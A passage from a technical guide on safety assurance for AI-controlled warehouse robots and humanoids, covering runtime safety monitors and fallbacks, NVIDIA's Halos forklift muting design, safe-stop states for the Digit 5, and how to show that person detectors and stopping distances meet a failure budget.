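2. Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop in time if the policy kept control a moment longer. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 30 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes respond and another 75 centimetres while braking. It therefore needs 1.05 metres to avoid a person who is standing still.
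3. If there is only just enough room left, the monitor blocks the policy's commands and the fallback takes over. It brakes the wheels and halts the arm.
4. The fallback keeps control until the path is clear and a worker has pressed a restart button.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. If it switched only when the person was 80 centimetres away, the robot would still be moving at almost 0.9 metres per second when it hit them. The monitor must switch at a greater distance if the person is walking towards the robot or the floor is wet, so the limits of the operating domain matter as much to a simple channel as to a learned policy.

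An override may not be good enough. Even with the filter in *VLPSA*, the robot failed to avoid a collision in about 1 case in 11.

### Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) presents an override built for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), widely used software for connecting a robot's components. Its navigation software is a conventional route planner, but the override treats it as untrusted, as it would a learned policy.

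A separate safety program reads distances from the robot's laser scanner and sends a stop message if anything is within 5 centimetres. Another program sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It normally passes on speed commands unchanged, but after a stop message it replaces them with zero.

These programs are small enough that the researchers could prove properties of them. The safety program has a single rule. An automatic checker explored every way the program could run and confirmed that whenever it records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. The researchers also proved that a stop request always results in a command of zero speed, but only for a model of the intermediate program, not for the code that runs on the robot.

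The words "believes" and "eventually" weaken the first result. A belief here is a fact that the program has stored, and the program stores "stopped" right after sending the stop command, without measuring whether the wheels are turning. The checker also cannot handle deadlines, so a robot that stopped a minute after hitting someone would satisfy the property. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the proof lacks timing and leave this to future work. This gap is serious for a claim about human safety, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second.

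The safety program could also crash. The robot drives on unless it receives a stop message, so if the program crashes, the robot keeps moving as if no danger had been found. Industrial safety circuits usually let a machine move only while it keeps receiving a permission signal, so a cut cable stops it.

The researchers tested the override in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while the robot was driving. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time an obstacle came too close. In the simulation, it stopped so often that the researchers had to adjust the route planner to keep the robot out of unsafe areas, and even then the safety program intervened several times. Because these tests were demonstrations of feasibility, they provide little evidence of how often the override would fail.

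### Shared sensors and needless stops

In the Safe-ROS prototype, the safety program and the navigation software use the same laser scanner and the same computer. If the scanner misses an obstacle, the navigation software keeps driving and the safety program does not stop the robot. Benjumea and colleagues wrote the two in different programming languages, so one programming mistake is less likely to affect both, but this doesn't protect against a faulty scanner. They say a final system should separate the two, ideally with different processors and redundant sensors.

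Separate sensors can fail together. Two cameras from different makers will both work poorly in fog, and a camera and a laser scanner may both miss a worker behind a stack of pallets. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that would make every sensor fail at once, and choosing sensors with different weaknesses helps. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, while a camera can cover the space above the scanner's beam.

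Needless stops can become a safety problem. Suppose the channel needlessly stops the illustrative robot six times an hour, and a worker takes 30 seconds to restart it each time. The robot loses 5% of its working time, and somebody has to walk into the aisle for every restart. A supervisor then has a reason to shorten the stopping distance or bypass the scanner, much as Kenji Urada hopped over the fence. A manufacturer should therefore also set a limit on needless stops and test against it.

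### The parts of NVIDIA's Halos

Needless stops are also a reason to make the safety channel more sophisticated. In June 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software for robot makers. It runs on a computer module, IGX Thor, which contains powerful AI processors and a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections that should keep running if the AI processors crash. NVIDIA describes the island as SIL 3 capable, meaning a manufacturer could use it in safety functions up to SIL 3.

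One design in the package uses cameras mounted around the workplace to protect people from robots and vehicles. The table shows what each part does and gives an example of an error it could let through.

| Part | What it does | An error it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A trained model detects and tracks people and vehicles, and reports events such as someone entering a marked area | It misses a worker who is kneeling |
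| Input monitor | Checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and out-of-distribution inputs, for instance after the lights dim | It accepts a clear, well-lit image that the model misreads |
| Event fusion | Combines events from several cameras, forwards those that reach a high confidence threshold and discards late ones | It drops a real event because the cameras had only a partial view |
| Decision logic | Applies fixed rules to send stop signals, change the robot's speed or mute its onboard protection | It applies the correct rule to wrong information |

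The decision logic runs on the safety island and is a finite state machine. It has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so an engineer can check every possible transition. This makes it similar to the simple monitor in Simplex. But its information comes from a trained model, and isolating the logic from the AI processors does not protect against wrong detections. If the model misses a worker, the logic can work correctly and still let a forklift drive towards them.

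The input monitor checks at runtime whether the camera images resemble the model's training data, as the safety case assumes. If it detects a problem, the decision logic returns control to the robot's own safety functions. This is a sensible response to a failed light or a camera covered in steam, but it helps less when the image is normal and the model makes a mistake.

### Muting a forklift's protection

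NVIDIA illustrates the design with an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Space inside a trailer is tight, and the forklift's onboard sensors misclassify the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. In the proposed solution, the decision logic mutes the onboard protection, or temporarily switches it off, when the forklift is inside the trailer and no workers are in the loading area. Cameras monitor the loading area, and a virtual tripwire at the trailer's entrance detects whether the forklift is inside. The decision logic restores the protection if someone enters the area or the input monitor reports a problem.

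TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected this safety concept. Inspecting a concept is a much earlier step than certifying a working installation.

Muting is older than AI. Factories have long muted light curtains, which stop a machine when something breaks a beam, so that pallets can pass on a conveyor. They usually rely on two or more simple sensors that a pallet triggers in a pattern a person would be unlikely to reproduce. In the trailer, a trained model does this job instead.

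A perception error is more dangerous when the AI can permit muting of the forklift's own sensors. If the AI can only add stops, those sensors still protect a worker it misses, but if it permits muting, the same miss removes that protection. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a perception model that permits muting would be at usage level A1, because it makes automatic decisions inside a safety system.

The safety case now has to show that, whenever the system mutes the protection, nobody can get into the forklift's path before the protection returns. That requires evidence for several separate claims:

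- Nobody is already inside the trailer. Watching the loading area and the entrance does not rule out a worker who went in earlier to secure the cargo.
- The cameras cover every way in, even when someone has left a stack of pallets in front of one of them.
- The system detects people reliably enough. If someone walks in during muting once every 10 hours, a budget of 10^-6 collisions per hour allows it to miss 1 entry in 100,000, assuming that every miss ends in a collision.
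- The protection returns in time. If detection and signalling take 0.5 seconds and the forklift needs another 1.5 seconds to stop, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres. The edge of the watched area has to be at least that far from the forklift's path, and further if the forklift is reversing towards the worker.
- A lost or late message restores the protection. If the fusion step discards a late report that someone has entered, the decision logic must not treat the area as empty.

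A high confidence threshold for detecting people reduces false alarms, but it is a problem for muting, which requires high confidence that nobody is there. A worker half hidden by a pallet might produce a detection with 40% confidence. If the fusion step drops that detection, the decision logic receives no event and could mute the protection while the worker is in the area.

Developers can customise these steps, so a manufacturer could treat every doubtful detection as a person and require clear views of empty floor before muting. This would bring back some of the needless stops. Whoever sets the threshold still has to trade safety against productivity, although NVIDIA concludes that the two "are no longer in tension".

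NVIDIA also supplies a simulator that feeds artificial camera streams to the real hardware. Developers could use it to send a simulated worker into the loading area at every stage of the muting sequence, which would test the timing and decision rules well. How well it tests detection would depend on how closely the simulated workers resemble real ones.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

All these designs end by stopping the robot, which does not always leave it in a safe state. A robot arm can stop while pinning someone's hand, and Benjumea and colleagues note that their robot might stop beside something hazardous. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, therefore recommends that engineers define an approved way to exit each action. They can then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to act at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit.

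The problem is worst for robots that balance, because they fall over without power. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the weight of Agility's new humanoid as 284 pounds (129 kilograms). If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, seven times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres per second.

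Engineers distinguish between a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, and a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. The difference matters for a robot that can fall, such as Agility Robotics' Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. The usual industrial rule that a lost signal stops the machine therefore created a new danger.

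Agility next put a safety controller on the robot itself to intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt if communication fails. Agility says these measures still could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept these robots behind barriers.

The Digit 5, the model meant to work without barriers, can also move aside or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner. Sitting is a better candidate for a safe state than standing still because a seated robot is closer to the ground and should not need to keep balancing.

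The robot's onboard person detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, also mentions an independent safety controller and reports that FORT is contributing sensing from outside the robot and a pendant that a person can use to stop it. According to Claims Journal, the robot uses visual and sound signals to warn people when it is about to move. Agility plans to ship the Digit 5 in 2027, so there is no record yet of how well these measures work in customers' warehouses.

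Sitting down takes time and requires working legs. The robot's motors, battery and balance software must all function until it reaches the floor, so they belong among the trusted parts. The safety channel can take over the choice of action from a learned policy, but it still needs balance control, whereas the illustrative robot's channel needs only the brakes.

The manufacturer also has to consider what happens if a knee motor fails on the way down. Distance may then be the only protection left. A robot nearly six feet tall can fall on someone almost two metres away, or farther away if it is holding a box out in front.

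Agility Robotics claims "cooperative safety" for the Digit 5, meaning that the robot shares a space with people but stays at a safe distance from them. Tech Briefs (2025) reports a talk in which Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, contrasted this with collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. A claim of cooperative safety would therefore not cover a worker taking a box out of the robot's hands.

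Gill-Lakhowal's test would suit a robot like this. Developers could interrupt the robot while it is turning or lifting 50 pounds to a high shelf, and check that it always sits down safely. A simulator can repeat this thousands of times without damaging a robot. But the result depends on how accurately the simulator models the feet, the floor and the load. A small error in friction could make the simulated robot sit down safely when the real one would fall.

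### Whether AI belongs in the safety channel

The Digit 5 and the trailer-loading system both rely on AI to detect the people they protect, and some safety specialists object to this on principle. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman argues for a safety layer independent of the AI that steers the robot. One good reason for this is that engineers can put an hourly failure rate on a laser scanner but not on a trained model's mistakes. Another is that the scanner only measures distance, so the robot stops without anything having to recognise whether the object is a worker or a pillar.

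NVIDIA, by contrast, argues that traditional safety methods, developed for structured environments, no longer work when robots leave their cages. Bivans considers barriers and light curtains impractical for a robot that moves around a whole building, and adds that simple safety systems keep interrupting harmless work because they treat every situation as the worst case. Wise said that mobile robots stay safe by stopping when someone gets too close, but that "the core value of a humanoid is to go out and touch things". An interviewee in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* says that a humanoid coming down an aisle must first recognise that the thing ahead is a human and "not a stone pillar".

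NVIDIA, FORT and Agility all sell products that fit this view. Benjumea and colleagues, who are university researchers, also consider Safe-ROS best suited to bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards. They add that in other fields, engineers cannot always state the safety rules explicitly.

Even so, most of these arguments are about usefulness. A robot that stops for pillars as well as people still protects people, although it may get too little done for anyone to buy it. The safety argument for AI is stronger where a simple sensor would miss someone. A laser scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor cannot detect a worker leaning down from a ladder, and a distance sensor on the arm cannot tell a hand on the shelf from the goods beside it. A trained detector might recognize both the worker and the hand, and letting it stop the robot would lose only some working time.

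A reasonable compromise is to let AI add protection but not remove it. The trailer-loading system breaks this rule whenever it mutes the forklift's sensors. Such a system could still be safe, but its maker has to prove that the AI is reliable enough to operate safely without the protection it switches off.

The compromise is also hard to apply to the Digit 5, which depends on AI to notice the person it should avoid. For such uses, Agility Robotics proposes that companies measure their AI's performance, including how well they can detect its failures, and keep monitoring it after deployment for new conditions and declining accuracy. Both steps are sensible, but monitoring may reveal a weakness only after the robot has failed to notice somebody. An assessor would need to know how often the robot's person detection may fail, and the company's account gives no figure.

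The manufacturer of the illustrative robot can follow the compromise. Its safety channel has its own computer, a laser scanner near the floor, and separate cameras with a trained person detector. Either the scanner or the detector can stop the robot, and neither can override the other. Suppose 1 encounter in 100 involves a worker whom the scanner cannot detect, and the manufacturer reserves half the failure budget for the detector. The detector can then miss up to 1 in 200,000 of those workers. Without the scanner, the same half of the budget would allow it to miss only 1 in 20 million of all the workers the robot encounters.

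## Showing that perception detects people reliably enough

The person detector on the illustrative warehouse robot has to detect workers whom the laser scanner cannot, such as someone leaning down from a ladder. It may miss at most 1 in 200,000 of these workers. To show that the detector stays within this limit, the manufacturer has to turn "detect people" into a requirement that a tester can mark as passed or failed, and then gather evidence that the trained model meets it.

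### From a hazard to a requirement

The hazard is that the robot hits a worker it has not detected, so the requirement depends on how the robot stops. The robot needs 1.05 metres to stop for a person who is standing still. Suppose its cameras take 10 images a second, and the manufacturer wants the detector to have five chances to find the person before the robot must brake. Five images take half a second, during which the robot travels 75 centimetres. Allowing another 10 centimetres for errors in the estimated position, the detector has to work from 1.9 metres away. The requirement might then read as follows:

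- The detector finds anyone in the operating domain, including people who kneel, crouch, lean down from a ladder or carry boxes that hide part of their bodies.
- It reports them within 0.5 seconds of their coming within 1.9 metres in the robot's path.
- It never places them more than 10 centimetres farther away than they are. An error in the other direction only makes the robot stop early.
- It fails to do this for at most 1 in 200,000 of the workers whom the scanner cannot detect.

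If a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead of the robot, no detector can prevent a collision, because the robot no longer has room to stop. The manufacturer has to handle that case by slowing the robot near blind corners.

The detector also needs a limit on false alarms. At ten images a second, it processes 36,000 an hour, so if a single detection stops the robot, a false detection in 1 image out of 6,000 would cause six needless stops an hour. A requirement can also cover how steady detections are. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example that once a system detects a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8, that probability should not fall below 0.7 during the next second.

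### Evidence from the six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for organising the evidence for a trained component.

| Stage | Evidence it contributes | Example for the illustrative robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the trained component, given the rest of the system | The scanner covers most workers, so the detector's limit applies to the others |
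| Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness, with a check that they are the right ones | A report within five images, for kneeling as well as standing workers |
| Data | Three datasets, a log of how the team produced them and an analysis of gaps | Images from the height of the robot's own cameras, with ladders and reflective vests |
| Training | The model, a log of design decisions and the results of internal tests | The reason for the chosen confidence threshold |
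| Verification | Results on data that the developers have not seen | A separate team searches for workers whom the detector misses |
| Deployment | Tests of the model inside the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour | A check that the robot's computer keeps up with 10 images a second |

Simulation can help at the requirements stage without realistic images. Engineers simulate a robot whose detector only just meets the requirement, including its limits on delay and position error, and check whether the robot still avoids people. If the robot hits someone, the requirement is too weak, however good the real detector turns out to be.

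At the data stage, the team checks whether the datasets are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is hard because the data must cover many combinations of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that the data for most practical systems will have gaps, but the team must identify those gaps and explain why they do not matter.

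The developers must not see the verification data. If they knew that the detector had missed a worker under a conveyor in one picture, they could add that picture to the training data and fix that one failure, while the detector still missed workers under other conveyors. The verification team also has a different aim, which is to find realistic ways to make the detector fail.

Verification can include mathematical proof, but current proofs for images tend to cover only very small changes. A proof that a detector's output stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 gives an engineer little evidence of how well the detector works in rain.

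*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and counts 34 items of evidence that the full process requires. Having all of them doesn't guarantee that a detector is reliable enough. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so the required reliability has to come from elsewhere, in this case from the robot's failure budget. Hawkins and colleagues also require evidence that the test environment represents real operation, but their guidance does not develop that part of the argument.

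### Why average accuracy misleads

One example requirement is that the component identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Benchmarks report similar averages over large numbers of images. But to stop in time for a particular person, the robot must detect them at least once while it still has room to brake.

Suppose the detector misses people in 1% of images and has five images in which to find each person. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing someone in all five would be 0.01^5, or 10^-10, which is 50,000 times lower than the requirement allows.

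Suppose that one worker in 1,000 is hard to detect, perhaps because they are kneeling in dark clothes in front of a dark shelf, and the detector misses them in 90% of images. These workers add only 0.09 percentage points to the average miss rate, which can still be 1%. But the detector has a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance of missing one of them five times in a row. It would therefore miss the worker in about 6 of every 10,000 encounters, almost 120 times the limit.

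Taking more images helps only a little. With ten images instead of five, the detector would still miss 3.5 encounters in 10,000. If the manufacturer required two consecutive detections among the five images to reduce false alarms, the miss rate would rise to 9.6 in 10,000.

An accuracy of 0.93 could therefore be adequate or far too low. If the detector missed 7% of images independently, it would miss all five images of a person about once in 600,000 encounters, which meets the requirement, but if it always missed the same 7% of people, it would miss the person about once in 14 encounters.

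Real detectors' misses cluster in time. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that standard tracking software assumes detections are independent, although detections at nearby moments are highly correlated. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examined how this affects an automated car following another vehicle. Detecting the other vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more.

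A safety case can define the hazard as a run of misses. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case that connects the probability of such a run to the errors testers can measure in single images. The connection can vary with conditions, so a formula that works in good light may fail in fog.

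Tracking software can bridge some gaps by predicting where an undetected person has moved. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers the same detections, recorded by a robot among pedestrians on a university campus. The trackers' overall scores ranged only from 24% to 30%. But after one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right person in the right place in only 45% of cases, the next best in 37%, and the other five in less than 1%. The trackers also had half a second of detections before each gap, and they would have none for a worker the detector never finds.

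A miss rate of zero can mislead. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) describes an earlier laboratory test with no missed dangers but false alarms in 65% of images. The robot's stopping rule was based only on how far to the side a person was, not how far away, so the robot stopped for people who were at a safe distance. The paper recommends reporting missed dangers per event, the share of misses in which the detector gave no estimate at all, and how the stopping rule performs when given perfect information. With these measures, an assessor can tell whether errors come from the detector or the stopping rule.

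### Clothing, posture, occlusion and lighting

The manufacturer can look for hard-to-detect workers by testing one group at a time. Workers in reflective clothing are a good first group because they are common in warehouses. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2025) describes night-time tests in which three cars with automatic braking drove at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing the road. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, a Honda and a Mazda did not slow down. A Subaru avoided the dummy in every trial except one, in which the dummy was wearing the strips.

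The results also show why testers need to combine conditions. With the dummy dressed in white, the Honda did not slow when there was no street lighting, slowed by 95% under 10 lux of light and slowed by only 62% under 20 lux. A tester who checked white clothing only at 10 lux therefore could not assume that the car would do at least as well in brighter light.

AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports similarly mixed results from 2025 tests of four cars by the American motoring organisation AAA. At night, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. These rates do not apply to warehouses, which are brighter than dark roads and have robots that move more slowly than cars, but people in warehouses also wear high-visibility clothing.

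The same clothing can also interfere with laser sensors. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) found that distance readings from the reflective strips on orchard workers' vests were often missing, and used the readings around the strips instead. The illustrative robot's scanner and cameras might therefore both fail to detect a worker in a vest, so the manufacturer needs to test both on the same workers in the same vests.

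Posture and occlusion need similar care. The workers whom the scanner cannot detect are on ladders, bending over or partly behind something, and they may well be harder for a camera to recognise too. A random sample of warehouse staff would consist mostly of people standing in the open, so the verification team should recruit people to lean, kneel and reach from behind pallets, in the site's real clothing and lighting. The team should report the miss rate for each group separately.

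### Measurements in industrial settings

Published detection rates from industrial sites are far below what a safety case needs. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) mounted a LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses, on a crane almost three metres above the floor. They retrained five detectors on 29 labelled scans and tested them on 76 scans of ten new people. The best detector found 85% of the people within 5 metres, and another found 97% of those within 1 metre.

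Before retraining, when the detectors had learned only from driving data, the better of the two that Jayawickrama and colleagues could measure found 52% of the people within 5 metres, and two others found nobody. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a detector's results from another site or viewpoint. The 85% is a rate per scan, so it does not measure how often the detector would miss a person throughout an encounter, and 76 scans are too few to support a claim about rare misses. Jayawickrama and colleagues also had difficulty locating people precisely, although they counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by as little as 10%.

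Simpler sensors have limits too. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a factory robot that projects a line of light on the floor and raises a warning if something interrupts it. The robot detected a shoe but missed rubber bands and narrow cable ties in under 5% of trials. The line was about 50 centimetres from the robot, which is too short a distance for the illustrative robot to stop from full speed.

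The camera can limit how much a good detection result supports a safety case. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) covers robots for public places such as parks and libraries. One robot detected the test objects in most cases, but its collision avoidance could not count as a certified safety function because its camera was not safety-rated.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A manufacturer can add a monitor that flags out-of-distribution inputs, like the one in NVIDIA's Halos, and have the robot stop whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor supports the safety case only if the manufacturer measures how often it misses such inputs and how often it raises false alarms.

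*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains a common way to report both missed anomalies and false alarms. Researchers set the alarm threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of anomalies, then measure how often it raises an alarm on normal inputs. A perfect monitor scores 0 and a useless one about 0.95. The benchmark covers models that learn by trial and error, but the measure works for cameras too.

On the illustrative robot, even a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag 360 images an hour. A run of consecutive false alarms might cause only one stop, but the robot would still stop far too often. If the monitor caught 95% of the hard-to-detect workers in the earlier calculation, the robot would still miss a worker in about 3 of every 100,000 encounters, six times the limit. To meet the limit, the monitor would have to catch more than 99% of those workers.

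A monitor that flags images unlike the training data might catch very few of the people a detector misses, because an image with a worker kneeling in one corner can otherwise look much like that data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a monitor that instead predicts when a detector has missed a safety-critical object, which is closer to what a safety case needs. The paper treats this monitor as an extra layer and warns that it can also miss failures and raise false alarms. The manufacturer should test the detector and monitor together on the same encounters and count those in which the detector misses the person and the monitor raises no alarm.

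### Training on synthetic images

Real images of people in danger are scarce, so developers make synthetic ones. They can render a scene in a simulator, alter a real photograph, or use a generative model to make a rendered scene look like a photograph. A simulator also labels every person automatically, so no one has to draw bounding boxes by hand.

Synthetic images can work well for training. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt recorded drives through two South Korean districts in a simulator and used a generative model to make the simulated images more realistic. A vehicle detector trained only on the more realistic images scored 90% as high as one trained on real images when both were tested on real images. A detector trained on the raw simulator images scored only a fifth as high as the one trained on the more realistic images.

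*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes such losses to differences in object appearance, sensors, background and scene composition. Some of these differences are easy to overlook. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) found that simulated copies of two roadside sites contained no walking pedestrians, and that their laser scans had about 220,000 points each, compared with 50,000 in the real test scans. Comparing the contents of the real and synthetic data before training a detector would expose both problems.

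### Testing on synthetic images

A synthetic test can find failures that a real dataset is too small to show. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested a person detector in low light. On real images, its accuracy hardly changed with brightness, but the dataset had fewer than 100 people at the darkest levels. Pais and colleagues then darkened the raw camera data for 500 well-lit people step by step, reproducing the sensor's noise. The detector's score fell from 30% to 10% or less, and in the darkest images it found nobody.

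They also checked whether the darkened images were a fair substitute for real low-light photographs. In three runs, they compared 500 people photographed in low light with 500 darkened images of other people, matched for size and brightness. The scores were similar on most measures but differed when a detection counted only if its box fitted the person closely, possibly because the labels on real dark images are less exact. This is good evidence for using darkened images to study darkness, but it doesn't show that the detector would miss the same person in both kinds of image, because each pair contained two different people.

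Rendered scenes did much worse in the comparison by Lim and colleagues. They tested three detectors, all trained on real images, on real frames and matching synthetic ones. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections.

| Detector | Real images | Raw simulator images | After the generative model |
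|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors looked for cars, buses and trucks, so the figures don't directly measure how well they detect people. Part of the gap also comes from misplaced vehicles, as the corners of the simulated ones were on average 57 centimetres from the real ones. Even so, images that are good enough for training can still give a poor measurement of a detector's performance. A detector trained on the realistic synthetic images reached 90% of the real-data score, but FCOS3D scored only 61% as well on those images as on real ones.

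A test on synthetic images can be too hard on average and still too easy for one group, for instance if the simulated workers never wear reflective vests. Lower scores on synthetic images therefore do not necessarily make the test conservative.

### When a synthetic result counts as evidence

Similar scores on real and synthetic images are also not enough to show that the synthetic images predict real failures. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 workers in real images and 10 of 1,000 in the matching synthetic ones. The synthetic images indicate which workers are in danger only if the detector misses the same ten in both sets.

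A detector can even give the same answer on real and simulated images for different reasons. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested models that steer, find drivable road or find lane lines on 2,126 pairs of real and synthetic road images. They altered each image until the model's output changed, then recorded which parts of the scene had mattered. Buildings mattered less to the road and lane models in the synthetic images than in the real ones. They conclude that matching outputs do not show that a model relied on the same evidence. They did not test a person detector, but one could similarly recognise simulated workers by a crisp outline that real workers in a dusty aisle lack.

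A manufacturer should not use the same generator for both training and testing, because the test images would share the training images' errors. If the generator draws reflective vests as plain yellow cloth, the detector never learns to cope with glare and is never tested on it. The detector could score 100%, and more images from that generator would not reveal the problem. The generator might also leave a faint edge around each person, which the detector could learn to look for and then find in every test image. *UnrealEvent* (2026) reports an average precision of 0.888 for pedestrians when the training and test images came from the same generator, but it reports this result separately and also tests the detector on real recordings. A second generator helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. For example, two generators that use the same library of human figures may both lack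 kneeling workers.

Before the manufacturer of the illustrative robot counts a synthetic result as evidence, it should therefore show several things:

- The images reproduce the robot's own cameras, including their height, lens, exposure and noise.
- The detector succeeds and fails on the same people in matched real and synthetic images, in every condition for which the manufacturer relies on the synthetic ones.
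- The matched set contains enough failures to compare. A good detector rarely fails, so the testers may have to make both versions harder, for example by dimming the lights until the detector starts to miss people.
- The real images in the comparison played no part in building the generator or training the detector.

This evidence covers only the images, so a test that also simulates movement and braking needs evidence for those too. It also applies only to the detector used in the comparison. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of drone images, concludes that researchers must validate a synthetic test set for the particular task and models. If the manufacturer retrains the detector, the new version may rely on different features of the image, so the manufacturer has to repeat the comparison with real images before using the synthetic results again.

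## Showing that planning and control keep people safe

Even if the robot detects every worker, it must still stop or steer away in time to keep them safe. The manufacturer has to work out how much room the robot needs to do this and show that its movements always leave that much. Some jobs, such as cutting something next to a person's hand, are dangerous however carefully the robot moves, and these need a separate safety argument.

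### How much room the robot needs

The basic calculation gives the protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes as the shortest permitted distance between a robot's hazardous moving parts and any person. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates that specification, although ISO (2025) still describes the specification as a separate, complementary document.

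Suppose a worker walks straight towards a moving robot. The distance has to cover everything that happens until the robot is at rest:

1. The robot takes a reaction time *t* to detect the worker and apply the brakes. Meanwhile it keeps moving at its speed *v*, so it travels *vt*.
2. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. It takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and travels another *v*²/(2*a*).
3. The worker walks at speed *w* throughout, and so covers *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*).
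4. A hand may reach into the monitored area before any sensor registers it. An intrusion allowance, *C*, covers this.
5. The sensors may place the worker or the robot slightly wrong, which adds an uncertainty *Z*.

The separation distance is the sum:

*S* = *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C* + *Z*

Engineers usually set *w* to 1.6 metres per second, a figure that *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) traces to another standard, ISO 13855. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that this figure applies when nothing measures the person's actual speed.

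So far, the illustrative warehouse robot has needed 75 centimetres to brake from full speed, a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a position uncertainty of 0.2 metres, the formula would require 3.2 metres. Suppose its designers therefore fit brakes twice as strong and strap down the load so it cannot slide off onto the worker. The table sets the intrusion allowance to zero for simplicity.

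| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.2 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.12 m | 1.60 m |
| Robot travels before braking | 0.30 m | 0.75 m |
| Robot travels while braking | 0.375 m | 0.375 m |
| Position uncertainty | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | about 2.0 m | about 2.9 m |

An intrusion allowance of zero is lenient. The robot's scanner sits near the floor and detects legs, so allowing for a hand stretched out 80 centimetres in front of them would raise the first total to 2.8 metres.

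Small robot arms need much less room. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates 24 centimetres for an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 5 centimetres, excluding any allowance for intrusion or errors in the person's position. Engineers can also shorten the distance by assuming that people move more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. The same assumption would reduce the warehouse robot's distance to 1.4 metres, but the manufacturer would need evidence to support it, and people in the aisles clearly walk faster than 0.8 metres per second.

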